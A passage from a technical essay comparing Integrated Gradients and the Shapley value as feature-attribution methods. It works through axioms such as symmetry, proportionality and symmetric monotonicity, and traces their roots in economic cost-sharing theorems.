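2. Suppose that two of these features, i and j, are not equal at every point of the path. Then there is a stretch of the path on which one is larger, say γᵢ > γⱼ, and at both ends of which they are equal. Let a be their common value at the start of this stretch and b their common value at the end. Since the path is monotone and γᵢ exceeds γⱼ in between, a < b.

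3. Consider the model that equals xᵢxⱼ while this product is between a² and b², and is constant at a² below that range and at b² above it. Two ReLUs are enough to build it, and it is symmetric in i and j. Before the stretch both features are at most a, and after it both are at least b, so the model's output changes only during the stretch. There, the credit to i is ∫ γⱼ dγᵢ. Because γⱼ < γᵢ, this is less than ∫ γᵢ dγᵢ = (b² − a²)/2. By the same argument, the credit to j is more than (b² − a²)/2. The two credits differ, which contradicts symmetry.

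4. All the changing features are therefore equal at every point, so the path runs along the diagonal of the cube. Stretching it back gives the straight line from x′ to x. The speed along the line does not affect the integrals, so the method is IG.

The third step needs the flat parts of the model because x₁x₂ alone cannot detect every curve. A path that crosses the diagonal can enclose equal areas above and below it, and then x₁ and x₂ both get 1/2. The flat parts isolate one stretch between crossings.

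Neither axiom is redundant. The path with exponents preserves symmetry but fails ASI, and the curve (t, t²), stretched to run from baseline to input, satisfies ASI but fails symmetry. The monotonicity requirement is also necessary. With two features, a non-monotone path can go from baseline to input by switching x₁ first, return along the diagonal, and go out again by switching x₂ first. Its attributions are twice the Shapley value minus IG, and both of those methods satisfy symmetry and ASI, so this path does too. On x₁²x₂ from (0,0) to (1,1), it gives (1/3, 2/3), whereas IG gives (2/3, 1/3).

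### Averages of paths

The theorem fails if we allow averages. Take the curves (t, t²) and (t², t) on the unit square, stretch both to fit each box, and average the two sets of attributions. Both curves are monotone, so the average satisfies the shared axioms and NDP. It satisfies ASI because we stretch both curves in the same way. It also preserves symmetry because the curves are mirror images, so the second gives x₂ any advantage that the first gives x₁.

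For the function x₁²x₂ between (0,0) and (1,1), the first curve gives attributions of (1/2, 1/2) and the second gives (4/5, 1/5). Their average is (13/20, 7/20), whereas IG gives (2/3, 1/3).

There are infinitely many such methods. For n features, we can construct one by taking any monotone path on the unit cube and averaging the attributions over all n! ways of assigning its coordinates to the features. A path along the edges produces the Shapley value, and the diagonal produces IG. The table compares five methods on x₁²x₂, with baseline (0,0) and input (1, 1/2).

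| Method | One monotone path | Symmetry | ASI | Credits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG | yes | yes | yes | (1/3, 1/6) |
| Path with exponents | yes | yes | no | (4/9, 1/18) |
| (t, t²), stretched | yes | no | yes | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Average of (t, t²) and (t², t), stretched | no | yes | yes | (13/40, 7/40) |
| Shapley value | no | yes | yes | (1/4, 1/4) |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn introduce the restriction to one path by noting that a single path is the most computationally efficient kind of ensemble. Sundararajan and colleagues also stressed computation, since an image with 10,000 pixels has 10,000! orders to average over. But the number of paths is a poor guide to how much computation a method needs. Averaging two smooth curves takes about twice as much work as IG, while a single path that switches 10,000 pixels one at a time needs about 10,000 calls to the network, compared with 20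 to 300 for IG. Being more efficient also doesn't make a method describe the model better.

The 2017 paper's second objection to the Shapley value is that mixtures of input and baseline may look nothing like the training data. This objection applies equally to any method that uses paths along the edges of the box, whether it averages over all of them or uses just one. It applies much less to an average of curves that stay near the diagonal.

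A more principled defence starts from what a path means. Sun and Sundararajan interpret a path as a long series of tiny counterfactual changes, each to one feature, whose effects add up to the attributions. One path then corresponds to one imagined history of how the baseline became the input, which is easier to understand than an average of several histories. When there is a real history, such as a daily record of clicks and prices between two dates, there is a good reason to follow that path, though it will seldom be straight. Most model inputs have no history, and for them averaging over several possible histories seems at least as reasonable as choosing one.

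The single-path condition also differs in kind from the other axioms, which constrain the attributions themselves. Among methods that satisfy the shared axioms and NDP, a single-path method is one whose attributions for a given input and baseline are not an average of two other such methods' attributions. It is unclear why someone reading an explanation should care about this property. Lerma and Lucas defend the straight line more modestly, as the simplest path that works, and see no reason to replace it without some justification. That makes IG a sensible default, but the demand for a single path still looks more like a preference for simplicity and less computation than a principle of explanation.

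### Models on which the axioms leave no choice

Axioms can also single out one method without any reference to paths if we restrict the class of models instead of the class of methods. Sun and Sundararajan consider functions that are the sum of a multilinear function, such as x₁x₂ + 3x₃, and an additive function, which is a sum of functions of single features. On this class, only one method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry and ASI.

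One of their examples shows how the proof works. A firm's spending on an imported good is the amount a times the unit price p times the exchange rate c. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. We rescale by writing a = 4 + u, p = 1 + 11v and c = 1 + w/2, where u, v and w each go from 0 to 1. Spending becomes

4 + u + 44v + 2w + 11uv + 0.5uw + 22vw + 5.5uvw.

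The rest of the argument is the same as in the proof of Shapley's theorem. Each single-feature term goes to its own feature, and symmetry splits each product evenly among its features, since they all change from 0 to 1.

| Terms | Amount | Price | Exchange rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u + 44v + 2w | 1 | 44 | 2 |
| 11uv | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 0.5uw | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 22vw | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 5.5uvw | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
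| Total | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 |

The totals add up to the increase of 86, apart from rounding. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the final values instead gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5.

The same steps work for every function in the class, because shifting and rescaling a feature turns products of distinct features into sums of such products. If a feature has the same value in the baseline and the input, we shift that value to 0. Doubling the feature's scale then leaves both endpoints unchanged but halves every product that contains the feature. By ASI the attributions for such a product stay the same, but by linearity they halve, so they must be zero. IG and the Shapley value both satisfy all five axioms, so they agree on the whole class.

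Sun and Sundararajan use a slightly different list of axioms. They include completeness in their definition of an attribution method, then assume additivity, dummy, conditional nonnegativity, ASI and anonymity. When they include additive functions, they strengthen dummy to cover any feature that has no effect between its baseline and input values. Conditional nonnegativity lets them derive full linearity from additivity. Anonymity means that relabelling the features only relabels the attributions, and it implies symmetry.

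Because their ASI allows only positive c, these axioms do not single out one method. One counterexample is a variant of the Shapley value that averages only over orders in which all rising features switch before any falling ones. Relabelling and positive rescaling do not affect which features rise, so this variant satisfies every axiom on their list. Yet on x₁x₂ from (0,1) to (1,0) it gives (1, −1), while IG and the Shapley value give (1/2, −1/2). If ASI also allowed negative c, the axioms would single out one method.

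The proof still fails for x₁²x₂, which is not symmetric. Symmetry applies only to the sum x₁²x₂ + x₁x₂², which rises by 2 between (0,0) and (1,1), so each feature must receive 1. If x₁ receives w and x₂ receives 1 − w for x₁²x₂, then x₁ must receive 1 − w and x₂ must receive w for x₁x₂². Any value of w meets this condition, including 2/3 for IG, 1/2 for the Shapley value and 13/20 for the averaged curves.

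Sun and Sundararajan also show that IG and the Shapley value agree for every baseline and input only if the function belongs to their class. With two features, the diagonal from baseline to input divides the box between them into two triangles. The methods agree when the mixed derivative ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ has the same integral over both triangles, and this can hold in every box only if the mixed derivative is constant. For x₁²x₂, the mixed derivative is 2x₁, which integrates to 2/3 over the triangle below the diagonal of the unit square and to 1/3 over the triangle above it, so the methods disagree there. The methods can still agree for particular endpoints, as on x₁²x₂² from (0,0) to (1,1), where both give (1/2, 1/2) by symmetry.

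A theorem about a narrow class of functions can be more useful than one about all functions when there is only one function to explain. Sun and Sundararajan note that a method can be the only one that satisfies a set of axioms over all functions, while several methods satisfy them on the function at hand. Their theorem rules this out for models such as the spending formula. It seldom helps with neural networks, which usually apply nonlinear functions to sums of features. Even (x₁ + x₂)³ contains the term 3x₁²x₂, and the axioms do not determine how to divide it between the two features.

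## Proportional shares when only the total matters

The proportionality axiom requires that when a model's output depends only on the sum of its features, each feature's attribution is proportional to the feature's value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only attribution method that satisfies proportionality, ASI, linearity, completeness and NDP. The theorem based on symmetry assumes that the method uses a single path, but this one does not assume that it uses any path.

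### Average cost and investors

The axiom comes from pricing. Suppose a factory makes one good, and s units cost G(s) to make. The simplest way to recover the cost is to charge every buyer the average cost, G(s)/s, per unit. *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (Samet and Tauman, 1982) gives the example of a firm that makes red and blue cars. Colour doesn't affect the cost, so x₁ red cars and x₂ blue cars cost G(x₁ + x₂), and a red car should have the same price as a blue one. Friedman and Moulin call this rule average cost pricing for homogeneous goods.

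For models, the axiom applies when the baseline is zero and F(x) = G(x₁ + … + xₙ) for some function G. It requires a number c, the same for every feature, such that

Aᵢ(x, 0, F) = c · xᵢ.

If the features add up to s, and s is not zero, completeness gives c = (G(s) − G(0))/s.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain the axiom with investors. If the return on a venture depends only on the total number of dollars invested, each investor's payout should be proportional to the amount invested. If two investors put in 5 and 1, and the return is the cube of the total, 216, their payouts are 180 and 36. Sundararajan and Najmi use the same function to compare IG with the Shapley value, which gives 170 and 46. They find IG's result "a bit more principled".

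One reason to agree with them is that proportional shares do not depend on how investors split their money into accounts. Suppose the first investor moves her 5 dollars into five accounts of 1 dollar each. All six accounts now hold the same amount and are interchangeable, so by symmetry each gets 36. Her five accounts together get 180, which was also her proportional share before the split. Under the Shapley value, opening the extra accounts would raise her payout from 170 to 180 at the other investor's expense.

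Proportionality also helps when the cost depends on more than the total. *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems* (Samet, Tauman and Zang, 1984) considers two depots that each hold 20 units and two destinations that each need 20. Shipping a unit from the first depot costs 10 to destination 1 and 15 to destination 2. Shipping a unit from the second depot costs 1,000 to destination 1 and 1,500 to destination 2. The cheapest plan supplies destination 2 from the first depot and destination 1 from the second, for a total of 20,300. If each destination paid for its own shipments, destination 1 would pay 20,000 and destination 2 only 300, although destination 1 is cheaper to reach from either depot.

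For demands of up to 20 at each destination, the cheapest plan costs G(x₁ + x₂) + 5x₂, where G is 10 per unit for the first 20 units and 1,000 per unit after that. When both demands are 20, proportionality divides G(40) = 20,200 equally, and destination 2 also pays the remaining 100. The shares are 10,100 and 10,200, the same as under the Aumann-Shapley method.

### The theorem and its proof from cost sharing

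The theorem covers analytic functions and ReLU networks, wherever IG is defined. For these functions, IG is the only attribution method that satisfies linearity, ASI, completeness, NDP and proportionality.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive this from Friedman and Moulin's work on cost sharing. There, the additivity and dummy axioms yield the Aumann-Shapley method when combined with unit invariance and average cost pricing for homogeneous goods.

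The extension to models uses the same steps as the proof about ensembles of monotone paths. NDP makes the attributions for non-decreasing models cost shares, and adding and subtracting a linear function extends the result to all other models. This proves the theorem for the baseline (0, …, 0) and the input (1, …, 1), and ASI extends it to every other pair. Sundararajan and Najmi's failed 2020 version of the theorem left out NDP.

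Proportionality rules out the average of the stretched curves (t, t²) and (t², t), even with no condition on paths. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5,1), the two curves give x₁ attributions of 165.5 and 192.5. Their average is 179, but proportionality requires 180.

Without ASI, proportionality would not be enough to single out IG. A method could use two curves for each input, on opposite sides of the straight line, whose deviations from the line cancel whenever the curves reach the same total. For the input (1,1), the curves (t, t²) and (t², t) are such a pair. Averaging the attributions from the two curves gives proportional shares for every function of the total, but for x₁²x₂ it gives (13/20, 7/20) instead of IG's (2/3, 1/3).

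Rationing gives an intuition for why a rule about totals leads to a straight line. Suppose people claim amounts x₁, …, xₙ of a good, totaling s, but only u units are available. The proportional rule gives person i u · xᵢ/s units. As u grows from 0 to s, these allocations trace the straight line from zero to x. If each person pays the marginal cost of what they receive at each stage, the payments are the Aumann-Shapley shares. *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing* (Moulin, 2002) describes a general correspondence of this kind between rationing rules and additive cost-sharing methods, in which the proportional rule corresponds to average cost pricing for one good and to the Aumann-Shapley method for several.

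### From weighted sums to all smooth functions

Samet and Tauman's proof of a closely related theorem shows more directly how the axioms work together. The proof, adapted to attributions, starts with a zero baseline and an input whose features are all positive.

Proportionality applies directly to (x₁ + x₂)³ but not to (2x₁ + x₂)³. However, if we record the first feature in units half as large, its value becomes y₁ = 2x₁ and the model becomes (y₁ + x₂)³. By ASI, the attributions stay the same, so they are in the ratio 2x₁ : x₂. The same argument works for any power of any weighted sum with positive weights. For F = (a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)ᵏ, completeness then gives

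Aᵢ(x, 0, F) = aᵢxᵢ · (a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)ᵏ⁻¹,

which is also what the IG formula gives.

These powers are enough to build every polynomial, if we allow negative coefficients and weights of zero. For example,

6x₁²x₂ = (2x₁ + x₂)³ − 2(x₁ + x₂)³ − 6x₁³ + x₂³.

By linearity, the attributions for the left side are the sums of those for the terms on the right. At the input (1,1), they are as follows.

| Term | Value | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
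| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2x₁ + x₂)³ | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| −2(x₁ + x₂)³ | −16 | −8 | −8 |
| −6x₁³ | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| x₂³ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Dividing by 6 gives (2/3, 1/3) for x₁²x₂, a split that the shared axioms and symmetry leave open.

Two rows of the table need further justification. In x₁³, the weight on x₂ is zero, and no change of units turns a zero weight into a positive one. The theorem's five axioms don't include dummy, which would give x₂ zero credit directly, so Samet and Tauman use a limit. If the weight on x₂ is a small positive number ε, the model is (x₁ + εx₂)³, and its attributions at (1,1) are (1 + ε)² and ε(1 + ε)². As ε shrinks to zero, these approach 1 and 0.

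This argument requires that small changes in the model's partial derivatives cause only small changes in its attributions, which NDP ensures. Suppose that the partial derivatives of F and another function p never differ by more than δ between the baseline and the input. Then δ(x₁ + … + xₙ) + (F − p) and δ(x₁ + … + xₙ) − (F − p) are both non-decreasing, so by NDP neither can have a negative attribution. Since proportionality gives feature i the credit δxᵢ for the linear function, its credit for F − p must lie between −δxᵢ and δxᵢ. Its attributions for F and p therefore differ by at most δxᵢ.

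The same bound extends the result from polynomials to all smooth functions. For any smooth F, there are polynomials whose partial derivatives are as close to those of F as we like. The method and IG give these polynomials the same attributions, which approach the attributions each gives F, so the two agree on F too. If F does not depend on some feature, the polynomials can leave it out, so dummy follows from the five axioms. For ReLU networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use NDP to bound the attributions above and below by those for smooth functions.

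For polynomials, we can avoid the limit. The function x₁ equals (2x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂), so its attributions at (1,1) are (2,1) − (1,1) = (1,0). Higher powers of x₁ work the same way with more terms. So linearity, ASI, completeness and proportionality are enough to determine IG on polynomial models, and NDP is needed only for other models.

### The theorems of 1982

The theorem has close forerunners in economics. Aumann and Shapley derived their formula from games with a continuum of players. Billera, Heath and Raanan later used it to set telephone rates, and Cornell University adopted their scheme for its internal telephone bills. Two papers independently justified the formula with axioms about costs instead of games. Billera and Heath (1982), in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, proved that exactly one procedure has four desirable properties. Mirman and Tauman (1982), in *Demand Compatible Equitable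 Cost Sharing Prices*, also proved uniqueness, from axioms stated only in terms of cost functions and quantities.

Samet and colleagues list Mirman and Tauman's axioms, which closely match those of the 2025 theorem. Cost sharing corresponds to completeness, additivity to linearity, and rescaling to ASI without shifts or reversals. Positivity is NDP with the baseline at zero. The fifth axiom, consistency, takes the place of proportionality. It requires that if the cost depends only on the total, each good has the price that the total would have as a single good. Since prices must recover the cost, that price is the average cost.

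Although these theorems concern costs, Mirman and Tauman's version applies to all continuously differentiable functions that are zero at zero, including ones that decrease. It therefore already included the positivity condition that was missing from the 2020 argument about models. With a zero baseline and positive inputs, it applies to smooth models with almost no change.

Samet and Tauman also worked out what the other four axioms allow if prices need not recover the cost. They proved that the price of good i must have the form

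∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(tx) dμ(t),

where μ assigns non-negative weights to the points on the straight line from zero to x, and is the same for every cost function. The other axioms therefore already confine the method to the straight line, and completeness makes the weights uniform. If all the weight is at t = 1, the price is the partial derivative at the input. For x₁²x₂ at (1,1), this gives (2,1), which is in the same ratio as IG's attributions but adds up to 3 instead of 1.

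Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, derives the dummy axiom without taking a limit. The proof uses a stronger form of consistency that also applies when only some of the goods can be merged. Suppose a good with price p has no effect on the cost. In the cost function, we replace its quantity with one third of the quantity of one new good plus two thirds of the quantity of another. By consistency and rescaling, the new goods have prices p/3 and 2p/3. But neither affects the cost, so by symmetry their prices are equal, and therefore p = 0.

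### Pixels, ages and incomes

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality at first seems more sensible for cost sharing than for models, and that its appeal depends on the application. Most models combine features of different kinds, and the two note that proportionality need not apply even among investors who contribute different kinds of things.

The axiom is easiest to accept when the features are parts of one quantity. Pixels share a scale, and if a model responds only to the total brightness of an image, it seems reasonable to give a pixel that is twice as bright twice the credit. Similarly, if a lending model uses only total income from wages, rent and dividends, the credit for wages should not depend on whether the bank records rent and dividends in one column or two. Proportional shares meet this condition, but Shapley values can fail it, as the example with the investor's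 accounts shows.

ASI extends proportionality to features with no common unit, such as age in years and income in dollars, whose sum has no meaning of its own. Suppose a neuron in the first layer of a network computes h(2 · age + income), with income in thousands of dollars. An extra year of age then has the same effect on the neuron as an extra 2,000 dollars, so the weights convert between years and dollars. If an applicant is 20 years older than the baseline and earns 20,000 dollars more, age adds 40 to the weighted sum and income adds 20. Under the axioms, age then receives two thirds of the change in h and income one third, whatever the function h is.

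In a network with one hidden layer, these exchange rates determine all the attributions. The output is a weighted sum of units, each of which applies a function to a weighted sum of the features. We can therefore divide each unit's change separately and add up the results. Take the model

F = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ − 2)

with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1). Each ReLU rises from 0 to 2. The first is split in the ratio 2 : 1, which gives (4/3, 2/3), and the second in the ratio 1 : 3, which gives (1/2, 3/2). The attributions for F are the difference, (5/6, −5/6), and these are the IG attributions. Someone who accepts the proportional rule for single units, along with linearity, has therefore accepted IG for the whole network, at least when no unit's weighted sum has the same value at the baseline and the input.

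The rule credits each feature in proportion to how much it adds to the weighted sum, on the grounds that a unit depends on its features only through that sum. But a feature's contribution to the sum can differ from its effect on the output. Suppose a model's output is 0 until an applicant's score has risen 99 points above the baseline, then climbs to 1 at 100 points and stays there. If age adds 110 points and income adds 10, the rule gives age 11/12 of the credit and income 1/12. The Shapley value gives all the credit to age, because age alone would raise the output to 1 and income alone would leave it at 0.

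For investors, the proportional answer still seems right. If a venture needed 100 dollars and received 110 from one person and 10 from another, the small investor would normally get a twelfth of the return, even though the venture could have gone ahead without the 10 dollars. The dollars are interchangeable, and nobody can identify which were surplus. It is less clear that someone who asks why a model approved an application wants credit divided this way.

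Features can also cancel each other, which does not happen when people share the cost of quantities they demand. Consider ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with baseline (0,0) and input (10,9). The output rises by only 1. Since ASI lets us reverse the direction of x₂, the proportional rule applies and gives attributions of 10 and −9, while the Shapley value gives 5.5 and −4.5. The proportional attributions match the terms of the weighted sum exactly, but they do not reflect that x₂ has no effect on the output while x₁ is at its baseline.

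Sundararajan and Najmi see another advantage in proportionality, which forces the method to interpolate along a straight line between baseline and input. With a black baseline, the images along this line are dimmer versions of the actual image. This is a good reason to prefer the straight line for images, but it does not show that credit should be proportional to a feature's part of the total, because it concerns the inputs at which the method evaluates the model. It is also a weaker reason for tabular data, where a point halfway between two applicants may be no more realistic than the mixtures of their features that the Shapley value uses.

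## Comparing features by their partial derivatives

Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's partial derivative is at least as large as another's everywhere between baseline and input, the first feature must get at least as much credit per unit of change, even if the two features belong to different models. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, for analytic functions, IG is the only attribution method that satisfies this axiom together with completeness, dummy and linearity. The theorem doesn't assume that the method uses paths or include a separate axiom about units, and the linearity axiom turns out to be unnecessary.

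### One feature in two models

Suppose a bank retrains its credit model. In the new model, an extra dollar of income raises the score by at least as much as in the old one, whatever the applicant's other features are. It would be odd if the credit for an applicant's income then fell. Monotonicity rules this out. It requires that if ∂F/∂xᵢ ≤ ∂G/∂xᵢ at every point of the box between x′ and x, then

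Aᵢ(x, x′, F) / (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ≤ Aᵢ(x, x′, G) / (xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

If the feature has the same value in baseline and input, its attribution must be zero.

Dividing a feature's attribution by its change makes the rule work for features that decrease. If the model is −2x₁ and x₁ goes from 3 to 0, the output rises by 6 and x₁ gets an attribution of 6. Dividing by the change of −3 gives a credit per unit of −2, which is the slope of the model.

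Every monotone path method satisfies this axiom. On a monotone path, a feature moves from its baseline value to its input value without turning back. Dividing each small step by the total change therefore gives non-negative weights that add up to 1. The credit per unit is the average of the partial derivative with these weights, so raising the derivative everywhere cannot lower the credit per unit. Ensembles of monotone paths satisfy the axiom for the same reason.

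Monotonicity also implies NDP, since we can compare any non-decreasing model with the zero function, whose attributions are zero by linearity. Monotonicity and NDP are therefore equivalent for methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy. Adding monotonicity to those axioms still allows IG, the Shapley value and any weighted average of the two.

### Two features

Symmetric monotonicity extends the comparison to different features. If features i and j both change, and ∂F/∂xᵢ ≤ ∂G/∂xⱼ at every point of the box, then

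Aᵢ(x, x′, F) / (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ≤ Aⱼ(x, x′, G) / (xⱼ − x′ⱼ).

Here too, a feature that does not change gets zero. IG satisfies the axiom because its credit per unit of change in a feature is the average of the partial derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input, with the same weights for every feature.

For other path methods, the weights differ between features. If a path from (0,0) to (1,1) raises x₁ first, the weights for x₁ lie along the bottom edge of the square and those for x₂ along the right edge. Two features with the same partial derivative can then get different averages. To satisfy the axiom, a single monotone path must give all changing features the same weights. They must therefore all have completed the same fraction of their change at every point on the path, which makes the path a straight line.

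Averaging over several paths still leaves only the straight line. As in Friedman's theorem, completeness makes the weights describe one unit of flow from the baseline x′ to the input x. If all the features have the same weights, the flow at every point is in the direction x − x′, so flow that starts at the baseline stays on the straight line to the input.

Ordinary symmetry is weaker than symmetric monotonicity because it relates mirror-image points. Swapping two features turns the slope in x₁ at (a, b) into the slope in x₂ at (b, a). A version of symmetric monotonicity could compare slopes at such mirror-image points, for features with equal endpoints. The Shapley value would satisfy that version, as would the average of the attributions along the curves (t, t²) and (t², t), but both are excluded when the slopes are compared at the same point.

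### A chain of equal slopes

On x₁²x₂, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), the axiom works through a chain of three functions.

| Function | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ | IG | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁²x₂ | 2x₁x₂ | x₁² | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| x₁x₂² | x₂² | 2x₁x₂ | (1/3, 2/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| x₂³/3 | 0 | x₂² | (0, 1/3) | (0, 1/3) |

The partial derivative of x₁²x₂ with respect to x₁ equals that of x₁x₂² with respect to x₂. Both features also change by 1, so x₁ must get the same credit for x₁²x₂ as x₂ gets for x₁x₂². Likewise, x₁ must get the same credit for x₁x₂² as x₂ gets for x₂³/3. This last function depends only on x₂, so by dummy and completeness x₂ gets the whole increase of 1/3. For x₁x₂², x₁ must therefore get 1/3 and x₂ the remaining 2/3. For x₁²x₂, x₁ must then get 2/3 and x₂ the remaining 1/3.

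The Shapley value passes the comparison between x₁²x₂ and x₁x₂² but fails the one between x₁x₂² and x₂³/3. For x₁x₂², the slope in x₁ is x₂². The Shapley value switches x₁ while x₂ is fixed at 0 in one order and at 1 in the other, so the slope averages 1/2 and x₁ gets 1/2. For x₂³/3, the slope in x₂ is also x₂², but x₂ passes through every value from 0 to 1, so the slope averages 1/3 and x₂ gets 1/3. The average of the attributions along the curves (t, t²) and (t², t) also fails the second comparison, because it gives x₁ a credit of 7/20 for x₁x₂² and x₂ a credit of 1/3 for x₂³/3.

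The proof by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn builds such a chain for every monomial, meaning a product of powers. With a zero baseline, the slope of x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ in x₁ equals the slope in x₂ of

a/(b + 1) · x₁ᵃ⁻¹x₂ᵇ⁺¹.

Each step moves one power from x₁ to x₂, so after *a* steps only x₂ is left. With more features, each step moves a power from one of the others to the last feature. The resulting monomial comes earlier in a dictionary ordering of the exponents, so by induction its attributions agree with IG. This determines the attribution of every feature except the last, and completeness then determines the last one. For other baselines, the same argument works with powers of xᵢ − x′ᵢ in place of powers of xᵢ.

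By linearity, the method now agrees with IG on all polynomials. So far the proof has used only equal slopes. It needs the inequality to reach other analytic functions, by approximating them with polynomials as in the proof from proportionality. If a polynomial p stays within δ of ∂F/∂xᵢ throughout the box, the credit per unit for F must lie between the averages of p − δ and p + δ along the straight line. As δ shrinks, this leaves only the IG value. (A version of the theorem also covers ReLU networks.)

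The argument concerns one input and one baseline. The single-path and proportionality theorems both need ASI to extend results from one pair of endpoints to another. This argument determines the attributions for each pair separately, so a method can't use IG for one image and the Shapley value for the next.

### Are dummy and linearity needed?

Dummy is redundant given linearity and symmetric monotonicity. The zero function is 0 times any model, so by linearity all its attributions are zero. If F does not depend on a feature, the feature's partial derivative is zero everywhere, as it is for the zero function. Symmetric monotonicity, applied in both directions, then gives the feature the same credit per unit for F as for the zero function, so its attribution for F is also zero.

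The linearity axiom is redundant if we assume the dummy axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use linearity to multiply monomials by constants and add them up, but we can avoid this by working with whole polynomials. Under symmetric monotonicity, a feature's credit per unit of change depends only on its slope (the partial derivative for that feature) as a function on the box. We call a slope settled if the axioms force this credit to equal IG's. We consider the case where there are two features and both change.

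1. Any slope that involves only x₂ is settled. It is the slope in x₂ of a function of x₂ alone, and dummy and completeness give x₂ the whole change in that function.

2. Now take a polynomial slope whose highest power of x₁ is k, and integrate it with respect to x₂ to get a model. The highest power of x₁ in the model is still k, so in the model's slope in x₁ it is at most k − 1. If we have already settled all such slopes, we know the credit of x₁, and completeness gives the credit of x₂. This settles the slope we started with.

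Repeating the second step proves the result for k = 1, then k = 2 and so on, which covers every polynomial. With more features, k is the highest combined power of all the changing features except the last. The argument with p − δ and p + δ doesn't use linearity, so it again extends the result to analytic functions.

Dummy and linearity can both be dropped for most pairs of endpoints, but not all. For the zero function, symmetric monotonicity gives every changing feature the same credit per unit of change, c. Completeness then requires c times the sum of the changes to be zero. If the changes do not add up to zero, then c = 0, dummy follows, and the method must be IG. From (0,1) to (1,0), however, the changes are 1 and −1, so c can be any number. Adding (1, −1) to the IG attributions for every model gives a method that satisfies completeness and symmetric monotonicity but violates dummy and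 linearity.

In cost sharing the baseline is zero and the quantities are positive, so this exception never arises. Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, proved for this setting that the Aumann-Shapley method is the only "symmetric" method that satisfies a monotonicity principle, without assuming additivity. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who took their induction from Young's proof, identify the condition as symmetric monotonicity. Ordinary symmetry would not have been enough to single out the Aumann-Shapley method, because the Shapley value satisfies both ordinary symmetry and the one-feature version of monotonicity.

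A related theorem concerns games with a continuum of players, none of whom matters individually. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, defines strong positivity as the requirement that if every part of a group adds at least as much to any coalition in one game as in another, the group's payoff is at least as large in the first game. Monderer and Neyman showed in 1988 that for a class of smooth games, strong positivity, symmetry and efficiency (the counterpart of completeness) single out the Aumann-Shapley value, again without linearity. Symmetry is a stronger requirement here than it is for a few features, because if each player stands for a tiny amount of some good, relabelling the players can exchange part of one good for part of another.

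### The Shapley value without linearity

Young also proved a theorem of this kind for the Shapley value in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982). Each player is either in or out of a coalition, so the counterpart of a partial derivative is the amount a player adds by joining. Strong monotonicity requires that if a player adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, the player's payoff is at least as large in the first game as in the second. The Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient method that satisfies it.

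The proof is short for two features that are either on or off. Let F = ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₁x₂. Switching on x₁ adds a if x₂ is off and a + c if x₂ is on. The function ax₁ + ax₂ + cx₁x₂ has the same two increments for x₁, so x₁ must get the same credit for both functions. The second function is symmetric and rises by 2a + c in total, so x₁ gets half of that, a + c/2. The same argument gives x₂ a credit of b + c/2. These are the Shapley attributions, and the proof doesn't assume additivity.

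Young remarks that this condition seems only slightly stronger than dummy, yet together with symmetry and efficiency it implies linearity. Symmetry is essential. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who developed the SHAP method for explaining models with Shapley values, claimed that it is redundant, but Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with a method that always switches the features in the same order. For x₁x₂x₃, as all three features go from 0 to 1, this method attributes the whole change to the third feature, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3. The method still satisfies completeness, dummy and strong monotonicity.

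Young's three axioms single out the Shapley value when features are either on or off. When features can take any value between 0 and 1, integrated gradients (IG) also satisfies them, as does the average of the two methods. Comparing the same feature across models, together with ordinary symmetry, is enough for on/off features, but for continuous features we have to compare the partial derivatives of different features at the same point.

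### Managers and features

Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, justifies monotonicity in terms of incentives. He imagines a firm in which each product has its own manager, whose bonus may depend on how profitable the product looks. That profit depends on how the accountants divide the joint costs. If a manager lowers a product's marginal cost at every level of production, the cost charged to that product should not go up.

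Some accounting methods fail even simpler tests. Young applies one of them, the separable costs remaining benefits method, to a Tennessee Valley Authority project with three purposes. If total costs overrun by 3,000, the charges for two of the purposes rise by 1,210 and 1,957, while the charge for the third falls by 169. Planners in Japan used this method to divide the costs of reservoirs.

Features have no managers and can't respond to incentives. Even for managers, the incentive argument supports only the one-feature version of the axiom. A manager wants to know whether cutting costs will lower the product's charge, and any monotone path method ensures that cutting them won't raise the charge. The part of the axiom that singles out the Aumann-Shapley method requires products with the same marginal cost function to have the same charge per unit. This requirement concerns fairness between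 products, so the incentive argument doesn't support it.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) finds no strong argument for linking even strong monotonicity to practical needs. That seems too pessimistic about the one-feature version, because people compare explanations before and after retraining a model. The comparison between features needs a separate defence.

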